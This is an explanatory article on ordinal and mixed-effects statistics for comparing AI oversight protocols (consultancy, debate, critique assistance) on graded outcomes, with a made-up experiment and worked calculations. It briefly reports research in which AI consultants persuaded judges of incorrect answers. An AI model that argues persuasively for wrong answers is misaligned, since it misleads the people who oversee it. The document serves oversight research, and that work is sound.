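# Ordinal and mixed-effects models for comparing AI oversight protocols on graded outcomes

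## What a graded oversight experiment compares

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, and this training rewards whatever the raters approve, including errors they miss. Raters miss more errors when the answers are harder to check.

Researchers run experiments to find out which oversight protocol leads to better judgments. A protocol is a fixed procedure meant to help a judge evaluate the output of a stronger AI. The judge may be a person or a model standing in for one. If every judgment is simply right or wrong, researchers can compare percentages. If judges give grades, say from 1 to 5, two kinds of statistical model help with the comparison. Ordinal models use the order of the grades without assuming that the step from 1 to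 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Mixed-effects models account for each judge grading many answers and each answer going to many judges, so that the effect of a strict judge or a confusing answer is not mistaken for an effect of the protocol.

### Consultancy, debate and critique assistance

In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. Anyone reviewing one chatbot's answer is already in roughly this position, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In experiments, researchers often assign the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and an incorrect answer the other half, to imitate the worst case, in which people giving feedback cannot tell the two apart. A judge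 who always believes the consultant scores 50%, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is an easy baseline to beat.

Open consultancy lets the AI choose which answer to defend. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), Roger introduced the term in 2024 for a version that also trains the AI to convince its judge. In open consultancy, a judge who always believes the AI is right exactly as often as the AI, which can be hard to improve on. Recchia and colleagues left out the training and chose questions so that the model alone got 75% right. After talking with the model, participants got 71% right. A finding that a protocol is better than consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of consultancy was used.

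In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model defend a true statement and another copy defend a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. A debate can also start from a single answer, which a proposer writes and a critic agrees or disagrees with. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this form in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

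Some studies add baselines to find out where a gain comes from. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes an unaided judge and double consultancy, in which two experts make their cases independently and the judge reads both. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the exchange between the debaters has added nothing to the two separate arguments.

In critique assistance, a model lists the flaws it finds in an answer instead of arguing for one, and the judge reads the list before grading. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave paid code reviewers a draft review written by a critic model. The reviewers could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own reviews.

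*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to it every time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found this problem in fact-checking. People relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

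### Why judges give grades, and what to analyse

Many of these experiments ask for a choice between two options. Every task in Kenton and colleagues' study has two candidate answers, and the judges in Carro and colleagues' study pick one of two statements. An answer key can then settle every case, but this restricts the research to questions that have a key, and much of the work that people will want to oversee has none. A research plan or a long explanation can be mostly sound and still contain one serious mistake. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and AI reasoning, likewise criticizes multiple-choice tests for forcing a binary score and giving no credit for reasoning that is partly right.

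Free-form work therefore tends to get a grade. *FrontierScience* (2026) marks open-ended research tasks on a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and counts seven points as a success. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) shows that the choice of pass mark can matter. In that study, a judge model rated free-text answers about videos, and 79.8% of items on the median version of the test received neither 0 nor 100. Multiple-choice scores were higher than free-text scores in every condition when the pass mark was 60 or more, but one of the comparisons reversed when it was 50.

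Collapsing grades also loses information. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters could label a sentence inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, accurate or not in need of attribution, and the analysis counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate. This was reasonable because the expert labels had only two values, but it meant the results could not show whether a form of assistance moved raters from "unsupported" to "inaccurate".

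Once judges give grades, a study can analyse at least three outcomes. The most direct is the judge's grade. A 4 is neither good nor bad in itself, so the analyst has to compare it with a reference grade that experts gave the same answer. Another outcome is the distance between the two grades, which is two if the judge gives a 4 and the experts gave a 2. This outcome is attractive because smaller distances are clearly better, but it doesn't show whether the judge was too generous or too harsh.

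The last option is to have experts grade the review that the judge wrote. McAleese and colleagues had graders score each review from 1 to 7, without knowing who or what had written it, on comprehensiveness, whether it caught a known bug, invented bugs and nitpicks, and overall helpfulness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue for examining reviews in such detail because two reviewers can recommend the same decision on a scientific paper while raising entirely different problems. Agreement between verdicts therefore reveals little about the substance of the reviews. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 separate criticisms and grade the significance of each correct one on a three-level scale.

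That took 469 hours, which is the obvious drawback. A subtler one arises in critique assistance, where the model may have drafted part of the review. The expert's grade then measures the person and the model together, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean that the person understood the flaw.

### The statistics in plain words

Jain and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The humans' labels were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. To test the difference, they fitted a regression with a fixed effect for the source of the label (human or AI) and a random effect for the conversation each sentence came from.

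A variable is treated as a fixed effect when the study is about its particular values, as Brysbaert and Debeer (2025) explain in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*. If the variable also influences the data but the researcher has no prediction about its particular values, it is a random effect. Conversation is an example, because some conversations are easier to fact-check than others but the study isn't about which ones. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes the same distinction in terms of sampling. The values of a random factor are a sample from a larger population, and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about that population. This applies to materials as well as people, so a psychologist who tests reasoning with a handful of syllogisms hopes to learn about syllogisms in general.

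The regression gave human labels a coefficient of 0.514, which means the odds of a correct label were about 1.67 times as high for humans as for the AI. The coefficient's standard error, which estimates how much it would vary if researchers repeated the study with fresh samples, was 0.185. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* warns against confusing the standard error with the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual observations scatter. Collecting more data reduces the standard error but not the scatter.

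The coefficient divided by its standard error is 2.78, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption of the model were true. It is not the probability that there is no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading and several others even among people with advanced statistical training.

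Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is at or below 0.05. For a given observed difference, the p-value depends heavily on the standard error. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two trials that both observe a difference of 3 between treatments. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1.

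The false positive rate is the share of tests that find an effect when none exists. With a cut-off of 0.05, it should be 5% if the test's assumptions hold. Treating related observations as independent violates those assumptions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times as large as the usual ones. If a reported standard error is a third of the correct size, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 51%.

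Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 participants because they calculated that this number would give them 85% power to detect a small effect. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that they will appear to contradict each other because only one reaches significance. This may explain some of the disagreement among debate experiments, though the experiments also differ in their tasks and judges.

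### An invented experiment

Suppose 24 judges grade 60 free-form AI answers (the items) on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts have already given each item a reference grade on the same scale. The experiment compares three protocols. In consultancy, which is the baseline, the AI that wrote the answer defends it and takes the judge's questions. In debate, a critic model responds to that defence. In critique assistance, the judge sees a model's list of the answer's flaws and no defence.

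Each judge grades 15 different items, five under each protocol. Six different judges grade each item, two under each protocol. The experiment produces 360 grades, 120 under each protocol.

The design is balanced so that every judge works under all three protocols. A harsh judge therefore lowers the grades under all three by a similar amount, as does an item that looks worse than it is. Carro and colleagues instead showed each participant a single debate, which prevents one debate from influencing the judgment of the next. But one judgment per person isn't enough to tell a harsh judge from a hard case. Some carry-over is possible in the invented experiment, so the order in which each judge uses the protocols is randomised.

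The data go into what Brysbaert and Debeer call long format, with one observation per row. Six of the 360 rows might look like this:

| Judge | Item | Protocol | Reference grade | Judge's grade | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J01 | A07 | Consultancy | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| J01 | A23 | Debate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| J01 | A41 | Critique assistance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| J02 | A07 | Debate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| J02 | A58 | Consultancy | 5 | 5 | 0 |
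| J03 | A23 | Critique assistance | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A study of written reviews would add a column for the expert's grade of each review. Judge J01 appears in 15 rows of the full table and item A07 in six, so its 360 rows are not independent.

### Three decisions that can change the verdict

Two competent analysts could reach opposite conclusions about debate from this table if they chose different outcome scales, modeled different sources of variation or tested different coefficients.

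An analyst can average the grades as if they were equally spaced numbers, split them into pass and fail, or keep them as ordered categories. With ordered categories, the model estimates thresholds on a latent scale of quality. The same options apply to grades of written reviews.

How far the conclusion generalizes depends on which sources of variation the analysis accounts for. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal regression in human-computer interaction research, reserves models with only fixed effects for independent observations and recommends random effects when the same people provide repeated observations. The same issue arises with items. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, separates an AI system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second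 estimate is more uncertain, and two systems can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population. Likewise, debate could beat consultancy on these 60 answers while the evidence that it would do so on other answers remained weak.

A regression on the 360 grades can include one coefficient for whether grades are higher under debate than under consultancy, and another for whether they rise more steeply with the reference grade under debate. Only the second concerns the judges' ability to tell good answers from bad. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge models found it equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. On a graded scale, this kind of persuasion could raise the grades of good and flawed answers alike, and a test of the average grade would show a gain.

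## Deciding whether grades can be averaged

The simplest analysis of the invented experiment averages the 120 grades under each protocol and tests the differences between the averages. A t-test does this for two protocols, and a linear regression does it for several while adjusting for other variables. Both are metric models, which treat the grades 1 to 5 as equally spaced numbers, so the average stays the same if a judge raises one answer from 1 to 2 and lowers another from 5 to 4.

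Judges may not see the change from 3 to 4 as equal to the change from 4 to 5. As Syiem and Velloso point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, people can move readily from 3 to 4 and yet reserve 5 for something exceptional. Grades are ordinal data, meaning ordered categories, so the letters A to E would carry the same information. An average of letters means nothing until somebody decides how many points each letter is worth.

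Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether ordinal grades can be averaged. For an oversight experiment, the answer depends largely on what the grades are for and on whether judges' impressions vary by the same amount under each protocol.

### How averages go wrong

Ordinal models assume a latent scale, an unobserved continuous scale of perceived quality, which thresholds divide into grades. If the judge's impression of an answer is above the highest threshold, the answer gets a 5; if it is between the two highest, the answer gets a 4, and so on down. The natural way to compare two protocols is then by their latent means, the average positions of the judges' impressions on this scale.

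Liddell and Kruschke (2018) used this idea in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* to find out what happens when researchers average grades instead. They first searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for rating items that run from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. There were 68 of these articles, according to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides.

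Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated three kinds of error that averaging grades can cause. In a false alarm, the latent means are equal but the average grades differ. In a missed effect, the latent means differ but the average grades are equal. In a reversal, the group with the higher latent mean has the lower average grade. A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows all three by plotting the average grade against the mean and standard deviation of the latent scale.

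Suppose, for example, that the thresholds are at -1.5, -1, -0.5 and 0, and that judges' impressions follow a normal distribution. The latent mean is 0.3 under both consultancy and debate, but the standard deviation is 1 under consultancy and 2 under debate, perhaps because the critic discredits some answers and makes others look stronger for having withstood criticism.

The mean grade is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of passing each threshold. For consultancy this is 1 + 0.964 + 0.903 + 0.788 + 0.618, or about 4.27. For debate it is 1 + 0.816 + 0.742 + 0.655 + 0.560, or about 3.77. The mean grades differ by half a grade even though judges are equally impressed on average. All four thresholds lie below the latent mean, so debate's wider spread pushes many answers down into the low grades. It also pushes many up, but most of those would have got a 5 anyway.

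If debate's latent mean rises to 0.6, its mean grade is still only 3.97. Debate then has the higher latent mean but the lower mean grade, so comparing mean grades puts the two protocols in the wrong order. The mean grades would be equal only if debate's latent mean reached about 1.14, and comparing them would then miss a difference of 0.84 in latent means.

| Protocol | Latent mean | Latent SD | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
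|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.3 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.1% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 61.8% | 4.27 |
| Debate, same latent mean | 0.3 | 2 | 18.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 56.0% | 3.77 |
| Debate, higher latent mean | 0.6 | 2 | 14.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 3.97 |

Collecting more data doesn't help. With 120 independent grades under each protocol, the false alarm in the second row would be significant about 80% of the time. With 480, it would be significant almost every time, because the average grades do differ and the difference is estimated more precisely with a larger sample.

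Liddell and Kruschke showed that averaging several ratings of the same answer doesn't help either. If judges graded each answer on accuracy, clarity and completeness, and all three scales had thresholds like those in the example, the average would be distorted in the same way. They also found the same errors in interactions, such as when a study tests whether grades rise more steeply with the reference grade under one protocol than under another.

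*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) traces these errors to unequal distances between categories, grades that are far from normally distributed, and differences in latent spread between groups. Unequal spread is the most serious of these for a simple comparison of two protocols, because if both have the same thresholds and spread, the one with the higher latent mean always has the higher expected grade, however unevenly the thresholds are spaced. Uneven spacing can still distort the size of the difference. With the thresholds above and a standard deviation of 1, raising the latent mean by 0.3 adds about 0.41 to the mean grade if the latent mean starts at -0.75, in the middle of the thresholds, but only about 0.07 if it starts at 1.3.

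Reversals also occur in real data. *Ordinal Models* compares ratings of two films on IMDb. A t-test put one film 0.14 standard deviations above the other. An ordinal model that allowed the films to differ in spread put the same film 0.20 below the other on the latent scale, and both differences were statistically significant. According to the slides, this example is cherry-picked and nobody knows how often such conflicts arise. Liddell and Kruschke therefore showed that averaging can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

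### The case for averaging

*The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories* (Labovitz, 1970) is the classic defence of treating ranks as numbers. Labovitz took 36 occupations ranked by prestige and scored them in 20 different ways. One system used equally spaced numbers, another used the prestige ratings from the original survey, and a computer generated the other 18 at random while keeping the occupations in order. All 190 correlations between pairs of systems were above 0.90, and 157 were at least 0.97. The choice of system also made little difference to the correlation between prestige and suicide rates, which was always between 0.09 and 0.15. Labovitz concluded that the error from treating ranks as numbers is usually negligible, and that doing so gives researchers more powerful and more interpretable statistics.

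This is weaker support for averaging five grades than it looks. A few dozen random numbers, once sorted, tend to rise in a fairly straight line, so the random scoring systems were bound to resemble the equally spaced one. Five grades have only four gaps, and one can easily be several times as wide as another. In Labovitz's own results for only ten occupations, the correlation with suicide rates ranged from 0.15 to 0.41 depending on the scoring system. Labovitz advised researchers to keep as many categories as possible, and conceded that treating ordinal data as strictly ordinal is the more conservative choice. The exercise also doesn't address unequal spread, which produced every error in the worked example.

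Robitzsch (2020) gives a more searching defence in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*. The article is about factor analysis, which looks for a few traits underlying the answers to many questions, but its main argument applies more widely. Ordinal models usually assume that the latent scale has a normal distribution. This assumption may be just as wrong as equal spacing, and researchers seldom test it. Simulations that favour ordinal models typically generate their data from a latent normal distribution, so a model with the same assumption recovers the right answer almost trivially. One could as easily design a simulation that favours the metric model. For items with three to six categories, Robitzsch considers ordinal and continuous treatments equally defensible.

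The reversal in the table shows how much a comparison can depend on the latent distribution. Consultancy and the higher-mean version of debate have the same share of 5s, 61.8%, but debate's other grades are worse, with four times as many 1s. No renumbering of the grades that preserved their order could give debate the higher average. Its advantage on the latent scale comes entirely from answers above the top threshold, all of which get a 5. The grades don't record how far above the threshold those answers lie, so the ordinal model infers it from the shape of the normal curve. Anyone who cares about the grades themselves would be right to prefer consultancy here, which also has the higher average.

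Sometimes the grades themselves are what matters. Suppose an organisation pays reviewers a bonus set by the grade each review receives. Each grade then has a known payoff, and the organisation wants to know the average payoff. The payoffs don't have to be equally spaced, and the organisation doesn't need a theory of how the graders chose their grades.

Payoffs are rarely known. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analysed the usual way of comparing text-generating systems, which is to average people's ratings of their output. The average is a valid estimate of expected utility, meaning how much the output is worth to the rater on average, only if the distances between ratings match the distances in worth. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers interpreted rating scales this way and only one gave a justification.

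They also proved that averaging can reverse a preference even if the rater sees the grades as equally spaced, because grades are rounded. Suppose raters round up. One system's answers are all worth 2.1, so they all get a 3. Half of another system's answers are worth 2.0 and get a 2, and the other half are worth 3.0 and get a 3. The second system is better on average, by 2.5 to 2.1, but its mean grade is 2.5 and the first system's is 3. Rounding can cause a reversal only when the true averages are less than one grade apart, but differences between protocols are often that small.

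In an oversight experiment, the payoff argument is strongest when experts grade the judges' written reviews, because a better review is worth more. It is much weaker for the grades judges give to answers, because a high grade for a bad answer is a mistake.

### Why order alone does not settle the comparison

Lumley (2021), in *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, argues that comparing groups by order alone, without distances between grades, is impossible in general, because an order on individual grades doesn't give an order on whole sets of grades. If a protocol reduces the number of 1s but also turns some 4s into 3s, whether the grades have improved depends on whether having fewer 1s matters more than losing some 4s. Lumley's example is a treatment that leaves fewer people feeling terrible and more people feeling slightly unwell. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two changes, and choosing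 a statistical method that appears to avoid the decision means accepting whatever weighting is implicit in that method.

One protocol is better than another on any scoring that respects the order of the grades if its share of grades above the cut-off is at least as large at every cut-off, and larger at one or more. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Consultancy dominates both versions of debate in the table. The usual ordinal models assume that one group dominates the other, which Lumley considers a strong but often reasonable assumption. A difference in means can be estimated without any assumption about the shape of the distributions, so in Lumley's view the common belief that ordinal methods assume less than averages do is mistaken.

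*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which dominance fails. Suppose 100 first-year Marines and 100 first-year college students rate how often they feel sad, on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". Forty Marines and five students answer "never", while 30 Marines and 20 students answer "always". The students have the higher average, 3.62 against 2.75, and both a t-test and a rank test would indicate that they are sadder. But the Marines are more likely to be sad all the time, which may be what a counsellor most needs to know. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking for dominance before comparing the groups on any summary statistic. In the invented experiment, this would mean tabulating the share of grades at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 under each protocol. If the shares cross by more than chance would explain, neither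 an average nor a single ordinal coefficient describes the difference adequately.

### Rank tests

Many researchers who distrust averages turn to rank tests, which replace the grades with their positions in a sorted list. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, or Mann-Whitney test, compares two independent groups. The analyst pools the grades, ranks them from lowest to highest, gives tied grades the average of their ranks and adds up the ranks in each group. Suppose three answers get 2, 3 and 5 under consultancy and three others get 4, 5 and 5 under debate. The ranks are 1, 2 and 5 for consultancy and 3, 5 and 5 for debate, so the sums are 8 and 13. Renumbering the five grades as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would leave both sums unchanged.

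The Kruskal-Wallis test extends this method to three or more groups. The Friedman test is for repeated measurements and ranks the protocols separately within each judge, so a harsh judge's low grades don't count against any one protocol.

Researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data, such as two grades from the same judge. The test doesn't require a normal distribution, but it ranks the differences between paired grades by size, so it still assumes that the distances between grades are meaningful. For example, one judge might give a 1 under consultancy and a 2 under debate, while another gives a 5 and a 3. The differences are +1 and -2, so the fall gets a higher rank than the rise. If the grades were numbered 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 instead, the differences would be +9 and -2, and the rise would get the higher rank. This changes the result even though the order of the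 grades is the same.

The same problem affects the distance between a judge's grade and the reference grade, one of the possible outcomes in the invented experiment. A judge who gives a 3 to an answer that deserves a 1 is as far off as one who gives a 5 to an answer that deserves a 3, but only if the grades are equally spaced. Fitting an ordinal model to these distances doesn't remove that assumption, because the subtraction has already scored both errors as 2.

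Even a rank test that avoids subtraction can give contradictory results when there are three protocols. Suppose every answer gets a 3 under consultancy. Under debate, 60% get a 2 and 40% get a 5. Under critique assistance, 40% get a 1 and 60% get a 4. If we compare the grades of randomly drawn answers, one from each protocol, consultancy beats debate 60% of the time, debate beats critique assistance 64% of the time, and critique assistance beats consultancy 60% of the time. With enough data, pairwise rank-sum tests would find all three differences significant but would not identify a best protocol. Lumley points out that only a ranking based on a single number for each protocol, such as a mean, is sure to avoid such cycles.

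Rank tests also ignore how far apart the grades are, which can make them less sensitive than other methods, and the common ones don't extend easily to experiments with several variables. None of the tests described here can account for judges and items at the same time, so they are poorly suited to designs like the invented experiment's.

### What researchers do in practice

Syiem and Velloso searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, for papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert scales. They drew 100 at random and kept the 94 that reported a statistical analysis of ordinal data. Excluding regression models and unspecified tests, they counted 527 tests, 319 of which assumed metric data.

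Nearly half of those 319 were supposedly safer alternatives to the t-test and its relatives. They included 61 signed-rank tests and 93 uses of the aligned rank transform, a method for experiments with several variables that subtracts averages from the raw grades before ranking them. Researchers often followed the Friedman test, which uses only the order of the grades, with signed-rank tests, which also use the distances between them. Syiem and Velloso suspect that some researchers think these methods make no assumption about distances because they are usually called "non-parametric". Only ten analyses used a cumulative-link model, the kind of ordinal regression they recommend.

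*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) is especially useful because it reports both linear and ordinal analyses of the same data, which papers rarely do. Thompson and colleagues asked 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to watch television clips and rate the quality of the captions and their own understanding on seven-point scales. The captions came either from the original broadcast or from speech-recognition software, and appeared with or without a delay. The study collected 4,832 ratings on each scale. The researchers fitted linear mixed models with random effects for participants and videos, then refitted the main ones as ordinal models with the same effects.

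The linear and ordinal models led to almost identical conclusions. In both, delay lowered ratings of caption quality, ratings differed between the two sources, and delay lowered ratings more for the broadcast captions, which lagged further behind. The results differed only on whether this pattern varied between deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers. That variation was significant at the conventional 0.05 level in the ordinal model (p = 0.018) but not in the linear model (p = 0.056).

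Thompson and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two models to the shape of the data. The quality ratings were only mildly skewed, and in each condition the highest and lowest ratings each accounted for less than 21% of responses. The models also agreed on the ratings of understanding, which were more skewed, with up to 37% at the maximum. The effects were also large. Delay cut the average quality rating of broadcast captions from 5.09 to 3.66, a difference that almost any reasonable analysis would detect with more than a thousand ratings in each condition. The agreement is less reassuring for oversight experiments, where differences are often small and the main finding may be a result near the significance threshold.

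### When the two approaches agree

Metric and ordinal models tend to agree when the scale has many categories, the grades are not bunched at one end and the latent spread is similar in every group. *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* (2025), a simulation study, found that scales with five or more points gave false positive rates, power and correlations close to those of the underlying continuous variable. A five-point scale is therefore not a problem in itself. The worked example also has five grades, and the averages failed there because most answers got the top grade and the latent spreads differed between groups.

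Both conditions are likely in oversight experiments. Capable models produce mostly good answers, so grades tend to pile up at the top. A protocol that works also naturally produces a different spread, which makes a comparison of averages least trustworthy when the protocol succeeds. If debate helps judges tell good answers from bad ones, their impressions of the good answers should rise and those of the bad ones should fall, which widens the spread across all answers.

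The standard deviation of the grades is a poor guide to whether the latent spreads are equal. With the thresholds in the example and a latent standard deviation of 1, the grades have a standard deviation of about 1.11 when the latent mean is 0.3, but about 0.50 when it is 1.3, because the grades are then bunched at the top of the scale. Bürkner and Vuorre conclude that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to find out whether a metric one would have been adequate, and by then they may as well use the ordinal results.

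Switching to an ordinal model isn't enough by itself, because the usual version assumes the same latent spread in every group. Given enough grades from the last row of the table, it would rank debate below consultancy, just as the averages did. The analyst has to let the spread differ between protocols, as the model of the film ratings did, and then check whether the conclusion depends on the model's estimates for answers beyond the top threshold. For the invented experiment, the sensible default is to fit this kind of ordinal model and report the mean grades beside it as a description. If the two lead to different conclusions, the percentages in each grade should show whether the cause is a difference in spread, a pile-up at the top of the scale or a protocol that improves some grades at the expense of others.

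## Building the cumulative-link model

A cumulative-link model is a regression on the latent scale that estimates where the thresholds between grades lie and how far each protocol moves judges' impressions along the scale. In its simplest form, the protocol is the only predictor. A full analysis of the invented experiment would add the reference grade and random effects for judges and items, but the basic formula stays the same.

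### From impressions to grades

We model a judge's impression of an answer as η + ε. The predictor η (eta) is the part that depends on the protocol. The error ε (epsilon) is everything else, such as the quality of the particular answer and the judge's mood, and varies randomly around zero.

Number the thresholds from the lowest up as τ₁, τ₂ and so on (tau). The grade is at most k exactly when η + ε is at most τₖ, which is the same as ε being at most τₖ − η. This gives the model's formula:

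P(grade ≤ k) = F(τₖ − η)

F is the distribution function of the error, so F(x) is the probability that ε is at most x. Analysts usually choose the logistic distribution, for which F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), or the normal distribution. The model is "cumulative" because the formula gives the probability of grade k or lower. The "link" is the inverse of F, which turns a cumulative probability into a distance on the latent scale.

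The probability of a single grade comes from subtraction:

P(grade = k) = F(τₖ − η) − F(τₖ₋₁ − η)

For grade 1 there is nothing to subtract, and for grade 5 the first term is 1 because every grade is at most 5. Five grades therefore need only four thresholds, one for each boundary between neighbouring grades.

The minus sign in front of η means that a positive coefficient goes with higher grades. Some authors and programs model the probability of grade k or higher instead, or reverse the sign, so the direction is worth checking before interpreting a result.

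The thresholds have to be in order, but the gaps between them can be any size. In *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*, Christensen fits the model to 72 ratings of wine bitterness, made by nine judges on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated thresholds are -1.34, 1.25, 3.47 and 5.01, so the gaps shrink from 2.6 to 2.2 to 1.5. A version with equal gaps has two fewer parameters and doesn't fit significantly worse (p = 0.25). An analyst can therefore test for equal spacing, although 72 ratings are too few to rule out moderately uneven gaps. The result also depends on F, since thresholds that are equally spaced under one distribution generally aren't under another.

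### Why the latent scale needs an origin and a unit

Nobody observes the latent scale, so it has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every impression and every threshold, or doubling them all, would leave the judges' grades unchanged.

Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. The percentages of the five grades under consultancy add up to 100, so only four are independent. The model has six unknowns (four thresholds, a mean and a standard deviation), so the analyst has to fix two of them. Analysts usually set the baseline protocol's mean to 0 and let F determine the standard deviation, which is 1 for the standard normal distribution and about 1.81 for the standard logistic.

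In the textbook chapter that *Ordinal Predicted Variable* works through, Kruschke instead fixes the lowest and highest thresholds half a grade inside the ends of the scale, at 1.5 and 4.5 for five grades, and estimates the mean and standard deviation. Positions on the latent scale can then be read roughly as grades, which some readers find easier to interpret. Both versions imply the same percentage of each grade.

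By the usual convention, coefficients are measured in units of the spread that the predictors leave unexplained. Adding a good predictor reduces that spread, so the coefficient for debate can grow even if debate's effect on the judges is the same. Coefficients from models with different predictors are therefore not directly comparable.

### A worked example

Suppose the logistic version of the model has thresholds at -2, -0.7, 0.7 and 2. The predictor is 0 under consultancy and 0.5 under debate. Critique assistance would have its own coefficient, also measured relative to consultancy.

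Under consultancy, the probability of a 1 is F(-2), or 0.119. The probability of a 4 is F(2) − F(0.7), which is 0.881 − 0.668 = 0.213. Under debate, every threshold is effectively 0.5 lower, so the probability of a 4 is F(1.5) − F(0.2), or 0.818 − 0.550 = 0.268. The full set of probabilities is:

| Protocol | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
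| Consultancy | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| Debate | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 3.3 |

With the logistic distribution, exponentiating the coefficient gives an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a grade of 4 or 5 are 0.332/0.668, or 0.50, under consultancy and 0.450/0.550, or 0.82, under debate. The odds ratio for debate relative to consultancy is therefore e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65.

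The odds ratio is the same at every cutpoint because the log-odds of a grade above k are η − τₖ, and switching from consultancy to debate adds 0.5 to that value for every k. For example, the odds of a 5 are 0.135 under consultancy and 0.223 under debate, again a ratio of 1.65.

When the odds ratio is 1.65, the probability of reaching a given grade or higher rises by a smaller factor. The probability of a 5 rises from 11.9% to 18.2%, which is 1.53 times as high, and the probability of at least a 2 rises from 88.1% to 92.4%, which is 1.05 times as high. Readers who aren't used to odds will find the table of grade probabilities more useful.

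Christensen explains two other ways to read such a coefficient. Debate may have moved impressions up by 0.5 or all four thresholds down by 0.5. The two are mathematically identical, so this model cannot show whether the answers seemed better under debate or the judges became less demanding.

### Choosing the link

The logistic distribution gives the logit link and the normal distribution gives the probit link, and the two usually fit almost equally well. In the worked example, a probit model with a debate effect of 0.29 would reproduce every grade probability in the table to within about one percentage point. The coefficient is smaller than in the logit model because it is measured in standard deviations, so debate raises the average impression by 0.29 standard deviations. When links fit similarly well, Christensen advises choosing the one that is easier to interpret. The logit link suits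 readers who want odds ratios, and the probit link suits those who are used to standardised differences between means.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* uses the probit link to reanalyse workload ratings from a study of training in virtual reality. The original analysis of variance, which treated the ratings as metric, found no significant differences between the training conditions. In the ordinal model, people who watched an avatar resembling themselves reported 0.68 standard deviations less physical demand (p = 0.019) and 0.60 standard deviations more stress (p = 0.037) than people who practised the task. These results are weaker evidence for ordinal models than they seem, because the reanalysis compared three conditions with a baseline on nine scales, and 27 comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance.

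A third option, the complementary log-log link, assumes a skewed latent distribution. Skew can be hard to distinguish from a difference in spread between protocols, which matters when a single coefficient doesn't fit the data.

### The proportional-odds assumption

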